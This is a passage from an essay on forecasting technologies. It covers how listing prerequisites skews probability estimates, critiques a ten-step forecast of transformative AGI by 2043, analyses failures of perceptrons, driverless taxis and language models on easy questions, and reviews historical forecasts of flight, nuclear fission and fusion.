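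### Experiments on listing

In *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (2004), the psychologists Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked some participants to estimate how long a task would take, and asked others to list its components before estimating. The tasks included holiday shopping, getting ready for a date, formatting a document and preparing food. People who listed the components gave longer estimates, and so underestimated by less. Listing made the most difference for tasks with many parts.

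This is a reason for forecasters to list a project's stages. Without prompting, people think of a project as one thing and forget the fiddly stages, much as Kahneman's textbook team did. Kaufman also defends breaking a forecast into steps as protection against this. However, the experiments dealt with how long familiar tasks take, such as shopping for presents, where people can remember from experience what the listed parts involve. They did not deal with the probability that an unfamiliar task succeeds.

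Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had earlier studied lists of causes, in *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to show everything that could make a system fail. Theirs was for a car that won't start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism, and a last branch for all other problems. Participants estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch.

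Those who saw the full diagram put about 8% under "all other problems". A second group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Based on the first group's answers, the second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", which now included the missing causes, but they put 14%. Experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions. When the researchers split one branch into two in another version, people judged that cause to be more important.

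Both studies suggest that people focus on what a list includes and give too little weight to everything else. In a technology forecast, a long list of prerequisites draws attention to ways of failing, while a long list of routes draws attention to ways of succeeding. Forecasters can guard against this by estimating the whole outcome before looking at any list, then estimating it from a list of obstacles and again from a list of routes. If the three answers are 30%, 1% and 70%, the estimate depends mostly on the choice of list.

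### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied the method to AI in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They define transformative AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This is a much higher bar than Karnofsky's transformative AI, and they stress that neither expensive superhuman AI nor cheap but uneven AI would qualify. They divided the path into ten steps and estimated the chance of each by 2043, given that the earlier ones had succeeded.

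| Step | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for work equal to a person's | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent good, cheap robots and make them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
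| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The result is 0.4%. Two of their other findings are relevant to whether the method always gives a low estimate. They tried higher inputs and concluded that a result above 10% would require probabilities that seem unreasonably high, and that even 3% was unlikely. They also applied their framework to 2100 and got 41%.

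The high estimates are a poor test of fairness, because Yudkowsky warns about exactly this sense that a number is too high. The ten estimates have a geometric mean of 58%, and a forecast of 10% would need a mean of 79%. Ten estimates of 79% in a row look bold, but few people would call any one of them absurd. The result for 2100 is better evidence of fairness, because it needs a mean of 91%, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were willing to give high estimates when they thought there was enough time. It also fits the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, whose median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. But the same researchers' median date for machines that do every task was 2042, and by that measure 0.4% by 2043 is more than a hundred times too low.

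Silver's mistake was to assume the same state of the world at every stage, and the ten steps can be criticized on similar grounds. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders state that each estimate is conditional on the steps before it. The fifth estimate should therefore describe a world in which AI already does the thinking part of any job for less than $25 an hour, and good robots are cheap. Companies in that world would have a very strong incentive to build chip factories and power stations, and could use AI engineers to help design them. A 46% chance looks low unless construction is slow for reasons that neither money nor intelligence can remove. That is a serious possibility, since factories and power stations take years to build even when demand is high.

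Some of the steps also overlap. More efficient algorithms would lower the running cost and reduce the number of chips needed, so the probabilities for the cost and chip production steps should rise and fall together. The estimated chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment is 38%, which cuts the forecast by more than half. But a war that delays AI by four years stops it arriving by 2043 only if it would otherwise have come in 2040 or later. Treating every serious delay as a failure is right only if the other steps finish close to the deadline.

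Events since June 2023 allow a partial check. By December 2026, none of the five derailments had stopped AI development. If those risks are spread evenly over the period, three and a half safe years raise the combined chance of avoiding them from 38% to about 45%, and the whole forecast only from 0.40% to 0.47%. The news on software matters more. AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as Inc. Russia reported, and such a result makes it harder to believe that the necessary algorithms are far off. But continual learning, which bears directly on the second step, was still on Hassabis's list of unsolved problems in April 2026. The price of AI output of a given quality has also fallen steeply every year, though nobody yet knows what a system meeting the full definition would cost to run.

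If a forecaster goes further than the evidence and treats the first two steps as already complete, the original estimates for the other eight still give only 1.7%. Counting the third step as complete too leaves seven steps, which depend on robots, chips, electricity and luck, and raises the figure to 10%. The increase is large because the third step's 16% was the lowest estimate on the list.

A less extreme revision has a similar effect. It puts the first three steps at 80%, 70% and 50%, robots at 85%, and chips and electricity at 75%, and it uses the updated 45% for the derailments. The product is about 8%, twenty times the original figure. Each number is debatable, but none is extreme. The two for robots and for chips and electricity assume that cheap AI would speed up the physical work as well. A forecaster who rejects that assumption and keeps the original 60% and 46% for those steps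 gets 3.5%.

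## What the failure of a candidate technology shows

A list of prerequisites applies to every possible design, but many critics argue from an existing machine that does part of the job badly. A failure point is a specific, observed way in which a candidate technology does not do what the goal requires. It can be strong evidence against that machine but weak evidence against reaching the goal, because researchers may repair the machine or take another route.

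Some failures follow from the design itself, and no amount of money or care will remove them. A Go program that examines every line of play fails in this way. Others are failures of scale or engineering, where the design could work but the existing version is too small, too slow or badly built. Programs that scored Go positions failed for these reasons until AlphaGo. Some failures appear only under particular conditions, as when a car drives well on dry roads but badly in snow.

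A proof that a design cannot work reduces its chance of success to zero. A failure to work at scale should change a forecast much less, because early versions of successful technologies usually can't do most of the job either. A failure under particular conditions matters only if the goal includes those conditions.

### Telling the kinds apart

All three kinds can look the same to an observer, who sees only a crash or a wrong answer, but the trend can help distinguish them. If the failure keeps shrinking toward a low enough level as developers add computing power, data or money, the cause is probably scale. For example, if an error rate falls from 20% to 16% to 15% with successive tenfold increases in data, the second drop is a quarter of the first. If that pattern continues, the rate will level off just under 15%.

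When a system lacks an ability, there may be no trend to follow, as critics say of AI and continual learning. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that present abilities are a poor guide in such cases. He reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which omitted question answering, programming and mathematics, all prominent AI abilities by 2025. For tasks that AI cannot yet do, he would start from the human brain, which he estimates runs on roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Developers already had that much computing power, so he blamed the remaining failures on learning algorithms worse than the brain's, and gave at least a 10% chance that researchers would find good enough ones by 2030. However, the brain shows only that some design can do these tasks, which may not be today's design.

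Comparing systems of the same kind also helps identify the cause of a failure. If one language model makes an error constantly and another rarely does, the error can't be an unavoidable result of what they have in common. If they all make it equally often, the cause may be their shared design or the training methods that companies copy from one another.

Finally, somebody may find a workaround. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model directed robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. Researchers then changed the control software so that the model could send several commands without pausing after each, and it succeeded in all 10 attempts, in a quarter of the time. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the control software probably caused at least some of the original failures.

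A workaround may work for only some tasks, though. In a separate test with a simulated humanoid robot, models that couldn't grip a box moved it by pressing it between the robot's palms. That doesn't work for laundry, and none of the nine models got any items into the washing machine.

### What a failure does to the whole forecast

Suppose a technology has two independent routes, with a 30% and a 20% chance of being ready by some date. The chance that at least one is ready is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If someone proves that the first route can't work, the forecast falls to 20%, and lowering it further takes a separate argument against the second route. A failure that only halves the first route's chance, to 15%, lowers the forecast from 44% to 32%.

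When one candidate technology fails, the forecast can fall less if money and researchers move to the surviving route. If the extra effort raises that route's chance of success from 20% to 30%, the forecast falls to 30% instead of 20%.

The forecast falls further when the routes share an obstacle. Suppose both routes need a solution to the same problem, which has a 50% chance of arriving in time. With a solution, the routes have independent chances of 60% and 40%, and without one, neither can work. The first route still has a 30% chance overall and the second 20%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 38%. If the first route then fails and nobody knows why, it becomes more likely that the shared problem won't be solved in time, and the second route's chance falls from 20% to about 11%. That chance drops to zero if the cause was the shared problem and nobody can solve it, but stays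 at 20% if the cause was specific to the first route.

The forecaster therefore has to find out exactly what failed. For one of the best-known failures in AI, the answer was a precise mathematical result that many people interpreted too broadly.

### Perceptrons

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron was a simple neural network that the US Navy demonstrated in 1958. As Mitchell recounts, *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights.

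In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved that no choice of weights would let such a machine do certain easy tasks. In the smallest example, the machine has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and must output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. Let the weights be a and b and the threshold be t. With both inputs at 0, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so t cannot be negative. With one input at 1, the output must be 1, so a and b must each be greater than t. Their sum is then greater than 2t, and so greater than t. But with both inputs at 1, the output must be 0, so the sum cannot be greater than t, which is a contradiction.

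Rosenblatt's machines also had a layer of fixed detectors between the picture and the weights, each connected to some of the picture's points. Minsky and Papert's theorems covered these machines too. Such a machine can determine whether a picture contains an odd number of dots only if at least one detector is connected to every point. If each detector is connected to only a limited number of points, no such machine can determine whether a figure is all in one piece for pictures of every size. This was a failure in principle, because adding more detectors of the same kind doesn't help.

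A network with another trained layer does not have this limitation. It can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on by using one inner unit that switches on when at least one input is on and another that switches on when both are. The output unit subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers added power, but they judged, without a proof, that extending their study to such networks would probably be fruitless. Many readers did not separate this judgment from the theorems and took the two together as a verdict on neural networks.

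In 1969, a forecaster should have given single-layer machines no chance at these jobs and barely changed the estimate for networks with more layers. Nobody had a good way to train the inner layers of those networks, but doing so was not impossible. Researchers had a workable method by the 1980s, but Mitchell describes the networks of that time as working on fairly simple examples without scaling up to complex problems. Around 2010, large datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods removed much of that difficulty. The pessimists of 1969 had misread the theorems, though any who expected a wait of several decades were right about the timing.

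### Driverless cars

Forecasts for driverless cars were wrong mainly because the cars failed under particular conditions. Besides the forecasts of millions of cars, Mitchell cites a 2015 headline in *The Guardian* predicting that people would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and several carmakers that had set 2020 as their target.

Demonstrations could mislead people about how close a technology is to being ready. Suppose a car has three common faults that each cause a failure once every 100 miles, and a thousand rare ones that each cause a failure once every million miles. It fails about every 32 miles. Fixing the three common faults extends that to 1,000 miles, a thirtyfold gain that makes the job look nearly done. Doubling that distance requires fixing 500 of the rare faults. A test fleet that drives 100,000 miles will not encounter most of the thousand rare faults.

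Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, now drives enough to encounter them often. The May 2024 figure below comes from Oh, writing for Sherwood News, and the later ones come from the forecasting firm FutureSearch.

| Date | Paid driverless rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | more than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
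| November 2026 | "over half a million" |

By November 2026, Waymo had 4,488 vehicles in 15 cities and drove about 6 million driverless miles a week. At that rate, a situation that arises once in a million miles comes up about six times a week. The fleet is still less than 0.05% of the ten million cars that *Business Insider* expected by 2020.

Rare situations still cause trouble for driverless cars. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. California then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Storms in late November also interrupted its service around San Francisco. AllMind AI's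 *Waymo's skyrocketing ridership in one chart* mentions federal investigations into how the cars behave around school buses.

WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* quotes Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco, who says that data show driverless cars are safer than human drivers, but that the cars often "can't understand context". A car can crash less often than people do and still make mistakes that hardly any person would make.

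Whether these failures block the technology depends on the goal. A car that can replace a human driver on any road has to handle construction zones. A taxi service can work around them by staying on city streets, as Waymo has done while it tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Avoiding freeways makes airport trips harder to serve, and Philip Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, considers those trips a huge fraction of the value Waymo could gain. A 2016 forecast that driverless taxis would be carrying paying passengers in several cities by 2026 was still right, even though cars that could drive anywhere had not arrived by then.

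The trend is harder to judge. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that cars kept entering construction zones even after Waymo took corrective steps over similar incidents in May. But Waymo's weekly mileage grew by about half between the second quarter and November, so an unchanged number of incidents would mean that the rate per mile had fallen by a third. There were too few incidents to tell whether it fell.

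Waymo's own forecasts haven't been reliable either, even though it has a working service. In its *2025 year in review* (2025), the company said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. FutureSearch now considers that highly improbable and expects the next published figure to be about 650,000.

### Easy questions that language models get wrong

Unlike a driverless taxi that handles routine trips but fails in rare situations, language models in 2026 solve famous problems but still miss questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions, in families of four closely related ones. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on each of four attempts. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of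 individual answers right, but passed only 86% of families on average.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right. If its errors had been independent, the model would have passed 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of question families, since passing a family takes 16 correct answers. It passed 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a few families. Kim, Gu and colleagues likewise found that capable models failed systematically on particular versions of school mathematics problems. Asking a model three times and taking the majority answer is therefore a limited workaround, because it removes random slips but does little about questions the model usually gets wrong.

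Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, partly because many of the questions included images. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 such questions out of 544. But the error rate was also at least about twice as high on questions with images as on those without. The most common errors were misjudging positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

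Kelly and colleagues also found that letting models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. If a model has misread the picture, more reasoning starts from the wrong facts. The small gain is some evidence of a deeper fault, but besides giving models more time to reason, developers can also change how they train them to process images.

The differences between models suggest that the failures are engineering problems. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4% of families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by leading models over six months. That progress is probably somewhat overstated, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed in May or June. Models from that period would therefore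 score badly partly because of how the questions were chosen. The exam also barred code and other tools, so its results can't show which errors a tool would fix.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on harder visual questions that three people had each independently answered correctly. With three attempts at each question, the best model solved only 65.6%. The leading models were weakest at counting, though GPT-6 Astra solved 27.5% of the counting questions, up from 10.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also solved 83.4% of the questions about fine visual differences, so its weakness is not in vision as a whole. Su and colleagues say that only a training experiment could show whether more data would close the gaps. Until someone runs that experiment, these failures seem to justify a likelihood ratio fairly close to 1 for arrival within ten years, and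 a lower ratio for arrival within two.

### Guessing and declining to answer

Language models also give confident answers to questions they can't answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this guessing. Of the questions a model did not get right, it calculates the share the model answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this rate was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on a version of the test that the firm revised that autumn. A flaw common to all language models could not by itself produce such a gap.

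A low rate does not always mean a model is good. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but be useless. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's ranking. The firm therefore also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which does not penalise declining.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, more than any other model, and had a net score of 46. This implies that it got 22% wrong, a guessing rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a guessing rate of 11%, which works out to about 59% right and 5% wrong. For every hundred questions, Fable gave about nine more right answers than Gemini and about 17 more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a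 right one does good.

Developers can evidently choose a point on this trade-off, so a high guessing rate is partly a decision about how a model should behave. If there were a fundamental limit, they would be unable to reduce wrong answers without losing many right ones. The evidence for such a limit was stronger two years ago. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* appeared in *Nature* in 2024, and according to the notes to its code (*LLM Reliability*, on Ecosyste.ms), later models still failed to avoid questions when it would have been prudent.

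The trade-off has since improved. In November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). A year later the best score was 54, on a version of the test that had dropped questions most models could already answer. Artificial Analysis also found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose a little. A forecaster who in 2024 treated guessing as a permanent feature of language models should have changed their mind by now.

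### Two readings of a list of failures

Once researchers have described a system's failures precisely, people can conclude either that the method is flawed or that the field now knows what to fix, depending on whether they are sceptics or optimists. Onlookers could have drawn either conclusion after Samuel Langley's aeroplane crashed twice in 1903.

The sceptic's best argument is that neural networks often learn shortcuts, patterns that give right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that researchers disagreed about whether larger networks and more data would fix this or whether something more fundamental was missing. If the sceptic is right, fixing the listed failures will produce a system that still fails on the next list. The optimist can reply that developers can't work on a fault until somebody has found it, and Google is offering prizes for easy questions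 that the systems that currently score highest on its exam get wrong.

What happens after a repair is better evidence than the list itself. If the method is sound, most repairs should hold and carry over to similar cases that the developers haven't seen. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of its 544 questions private, which makes it possible to check whether repairs carry over. Suppose a forecaster gives the method a 50% chance of being sound, and thinks a repair has an 80% chance of holding if the method is sound and a 40% chance if it is flawed. Three repairs that hold would raise the probability that the method is sound to 89%, while a single repair that fails would lower it to 25%.

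Given those numbers, Waymo's failed correction after May should count heavily against its method of recognising closed freeway lanes, but much less against driverless cars in general, because a different sensor, map or warning system might solve the same problem.

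## Missing pieces in earlier technologies: flight, fission, fusion and the HIV vaccine

Past forecasters also had to decide whether a failed machine was evidence against a whole technology, and in some cases the outcome is now known. For powered flight, nuclear fission, fusion and the HIV vaccine, somebody identified the missing piece early on. Popular retellings have changed several of the forecasts, usually making the forecaster look more foolish.

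### Flight

Octave Chanute, an American railway engineer who collected reports of flying experiments, split the problem of flight into ten smaller ones in the conclusion of *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894). He thought inventors knew enough to start on the first six, which included lift, the engine and the propeller. The other four were balance, steering, taking off and landing.

Chanute argued that the engine, which had seemed the worst obstacle, no longer was. Experiments suggested that one horsepower could hold up about 100 pounds of aeroplane in level flight. He estimated that the frame and pilot would take up half of that, so the engine could weigh up to 50 pounds per horsepower. The lightest steam engines weighed 60 pounds per horsepower in 1890, but by 1894 the inventor Hiram Maxim had built one that weighed 8 pounds per horsepower.

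Chanute considered balance the most important remaining problem, because losing it had caused nearly every failure he had studied. He advised inventors to leave out the engine at first and learn to balance in the wind. His only forecast was that people would fly "perhaps at no very distant day".

Seven years later Wilbur Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, told a society of engineers that wings and engines were good enough and that only balancing and steering remained unsolved. He attributed the slow progress on balance to a lack of practice. Otto Lilienthal, a German who died after a gliding accident in 1896, had made about two thousand glides, but Wright estimated that they added up to only five hours in the air over five years. People had wanted to fly for centuries, but few of those years should count as failed trials, because people had hardly ever practised balancing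 and steering in the air.

Wilbur Wright was too confident about wings. According to Lilienthal's tables, the brothers' 1900 glider should have carried a man while tilted only 3° to the wind, but it needed nearly 20°. Their 1901 glider had almost twice the wing area and still lifted too little. In a passage reprinted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, Wilbur recalled predicting after that season that "men would sometime fly, but that it would not be within our lifetime". Orville remembered the remark as "not within a thousand years". In a 1908 speech quoted in *Great Aviation Quotes*, Wilbur gave the figure as fifty years. All three versions are recollections, so his exact words are uncertain. He made this gloomy prediction only weeks before he told the engineers that one obstacle remained.

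The brothers spent that autumn measuring the lift of small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel, and in 1902 they made hundreds of glides in a machine they could control. A problem Wilbur had thought largely solved turned out to be unsolved, but the brothers could run cheap tests and fixed it within months.

### Newcomb's argument from size

In the month of Wright's address, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) that a machine able to carry a man would require a new metal or a new force. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. Newcomb concluded that small machines have the advantage and that the first successful one would carry nothing heavier than an insect. To carry a man, he thought, inventors would need something like a metal sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as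 a board and weighing no more than a ton.

The rule about size is correct, and Chanute had used it too. But it applies only if the design stays the same, a condition that appears in *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of a later article by Newcomb. The rule also doesn't determine the size at which a machine becomes too heavy to fly. Chanute had estimated that size from measurements and found that a machine for one man was feasible. Builders also didn't need Newcomb's metal sheet. Chanute's double-decked glider got its stiffness from a frame like that of a truss bridge, and the Wrights adapted the design. Their 1901 glider carried a man on 29 square metres of wing, a fourteenth of the sheet's area.

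Newcomb raised another objection on 22 October 1903, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024). An aeroplane stays up only because it is moving, so he asked how it could stop without falling, and doubted that any inventor had sketched a good answer. Chanute had sketched one in 1894, in which the pilot would tilt the machine back to lose speed, as a landing bird does. Wright had told the engineers in 1901 that he and his brother landed without injury at more than 20 miles an hour (about 30 feet a second). Newcomb was imagining speeds of several hundred feet a second.

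According to Today in Science History, Newcomb called it "quite likely" in the same article that the twentieth century would find natural forces to carry people between continents faster than a bird. Popular accounts often claim instead that he thought flight was impossible. He was wrong about which discoveries flight required, and he doubted the one approach that was about to work.

### Langley's crashes and the Wrights' success

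Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had the best-funded project. In 1896 one of his unmanned steam-driven models flew more than half a mile. The models weighed about 24 pounds, according to *The “Air-Runners”*. To carry a man, Langley simply scaled up the design, as the curator Peter Jakab explains in Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*. The full-size machine was four times as long and as wide, which gave it about sixteen times the wing area, but it weighed about 850 pounds, 35 times as much as a model. Each square foot of wing therefore had to carry about twice the load, and the longer spars bent more easily.

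On 7 October 1903 Langley's machine slid off its catapult into the Potomac River. On 8 December its rear wings folded up as it left the catapult. Langley blamed the launching gear, but *Rebuilding a Reputation*, an account of the Smithsonian's later efforts to restore his name, cites photographs of the wings twisting. Tests on model wings at the University of Toronto in 2004 also found that the structure was too weak. The Army, which had paid Langley $50,000, concluded that a useful machine "on these lines" would take years more work. That was a fair judgment of Langley's design, but it did not rule out other designs.

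Two days after the first crash, the *New York Times* editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* drew a much broader conclusion, famously predicting that an aeroplane would take one to ten million years. The writer supposed that evolution might need a thousand years to make a bird with rudimentary wings fly well, or ten thousand if it started with no wings, and then allowed human inventors a thousand times as long. The figure is closer to a joke than a forecast, although the writer's doubts were evidently real. According to the Library of Congress timeline in *The Wilbur and Orville Wright Papers*, the brothers began assembling their powered machine the day the editorial appeared.

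The Wright brothers made four flights on 17 December 1903. Wright State University Libraries' *December 17 1903 Success Four Flights* (2017) gives the first as 120 feet in 12 seconds and the longest as 852 feet in 59 seconds, though Orville reported 57 seconds for the longest in his telegram home. After a short, damaging attempt three days earlier, Wilbur had sent a telegram ending "success assured keep quiet", which their father Milton copied into his diary (*Diary Entry*, 1903). Outsiders would have seen little of this progress.

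Langley's first crash should have changed a forecast less if the forecaster knew of the Wrights. Suppose someone gave flight a 20% chance within two years. If they knew that the Wrights had a controllable glider, they might have thought Langley's crash was 85% likely if flight was near and 95% likely if it wasn't, which lowers the forecast only to 18%. Someone who thought that only Langley could succeed soon might have put the chance of a crash at 40% if flight was near, and should have lowered the forecast to under 10%. Chanute had introduced Wilbur's 1901 address in public, so anyone who looked could have known of the Wrights.

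Chanute's list also contained fewer separate obstacles to a first flight than it seemed to. The Wrights handled balance and steering with one system, a movable surface in front and wings that the pilot could twist. Chanute also wanted a machine that could take off under all conditions and land anywhere. The 1903 machine could do neither, since it took off into a 21-mile-an-hour wind and landed on sand. A first flight therefore depended mainly on one problem, which already had a promising solution. A forecaster in 1901 who gave each of Chanute's last four problems a 30% chance of being solved within ten years and multiplied the chances would have put the odds at only 0.8%. A careful reader of Chanute and Wright could not have predicted the exact year, but could reasonably have given flight an even chance within ten years.

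### Fission

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that getting power from atoms was "moonshine", though newspapers printed different versions of his words. According to *The Times*, he reasoned that a proton fired at an atom could release more energy than it carried, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the process as a whole lost energy. He was right about that method but wrong to extend the conclusion to every other method.

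Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read the report and thought of a way around the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more. After 80 doublings, the reactions would involve about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, but the missing piece was a fact about nature, and no one knew which element, if any, would work.

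There were only about ninety elements to test, but researchers still missed fission when they produced it. In Rome in 1934, Enrico Fermi's group fired neutrons at one element after another. When they reached uranium, they detected new radioactivity and believed they had made heavier elements. They had split the nucleus, but a foil over the uranium stopped the fragments from reaching the detector. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but nobody tested her idea.

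Szilard worked on other elements without success. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that maintaining the patent no longer seemed necessary. Within a day, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin submitted the paper reporting that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the nucleus had split. Szilard withdrew his letter early the next year. He had expected a chain reaction more strongly than almost anyone, but he was least confident just before the discovery. His doubt was reasonable given the tests he had seen, although he had not tested uranium properly.

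Once physicists knew that uranium splits, the main question was whether it released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Szilard later recalled that Fermi called this a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, said ten per cent. Popular accounts exaggerate this into a declaration that a chain reaction was impossible. Szilard and Walter Zinn settled the question in March 1939 with a small experiment at Columbia University that found about two neutrons per fission. A team in Paris got a similar result the same month.

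### The bomb estimate and the reactor

In February 1939, Niels Bohr worked out that slow neutrons mostly split uranium-235, a form that makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. He doubted that a bomb was practical because uranium-235 is chemically almost identical to the rest, which makes it extremely hard to separate. Edward Teller recalled Bohr saying that a bomb would require turning the United States into one huge factory.

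That objection depended on how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, which most physicists assumed was tons. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, calculated the amount for nearly pure uranium-235. A lump must be large enough that neutrons usually hit a nucleus before they escape through the surface. Frisch and Peierls got a radius of about 2 centimetres and a mass of about 600 grams, and suggested a kilogram as a suitable size for a bomb.

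Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was far too low. A bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, though surrounding it with a material that reflects neutrons cuts this considerably. They had greatly overestimated how readily neutrons split the nucleus, which made their radius about four and a half times too small. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, their mass was about ninety times too small. But they were right that a bomb needed kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tons, and this persuaded the British government that a separation plant was worth considering. Bohr's estimate of the effort was also good, since the American project employed over 100,000 people at its peak, and he was wrong only in supposing that no country would do it.

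Fermi and Szilard planned a reactor that would use natural uranium, so it needed no isotope separation. Blocks of graphite would slow the neutrons, making them much more likely to split uranium-235. To sustain the reaction, each neutron had to lead to more than one new neutron on average. Fermi's team could estimate this average from piles too small to sustain a reaction, by measuring how quickly the number of neutrons fell with distance from a source. In 1941 the estimate for an indefinitely large pile was 0.87. Purer graphite and uranium raised it to just above 1 by the summer of 1942, and a full-size reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December that year.

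A careful forecaster in 1933 could have given nuclear power only a small chance of arriving within ten years, because nobody knew whether any element could sustain a chain reaction. By April 1939 the forecaster should have raised that estimate a great deal, and by the summer of 1942 a working reactor was close to certain. Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic power stood for a little over nine years, and nearly all the evidence against it came in the last four.

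### Fusion

Fusion joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. Physicists were familiar with the process, which powers the stars, long before anyone tried to use it, and hydrogen bombs had released fusion energy by 1952. The missing piece was a way to keep the fuel hot and dense for long enough without a bomb. In August 1955, at a United Nations conference in Geneva, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that a method of controlled fusion would be found "within the next two decades".

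John Lawson, an engineer at the British laboratory at Harwell, worked out the exact requirement in a report written that year and published in 1957. Fuel at many millions of degrees constantly loses heat, so a reactor must produce energy at least fast enough to replace the loss. For the easiest fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen, one version of the calculation takes four steps.

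1. Let n be the number of fuel nuclei in a cubic metre and T their temperature, in units of energy. The nuclei and their electrons together hold an energy of 3nT.
2. If the fuel would lose this energy in a typical time τ, it loses 3nT/τ each second.
3. Reactions occur at a rate of n²R/4, where R depends on temperature. Each one leaves an energy E in the fuel, carried by a helium nucleus.
4. For the fuel to keep itself hot, n²RE/4 must be at least 3nT/τ. Rearranging and multiplying by T gives

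nTτ ≥ 12T² / (RE).

The left side is called the triple product. The right side is lowest at around 160 million degrees, where it is about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. Engineers can compare any machine's triple product with that number, so they can measure progress precisely, which is possible for few other unsolved problems in technology.

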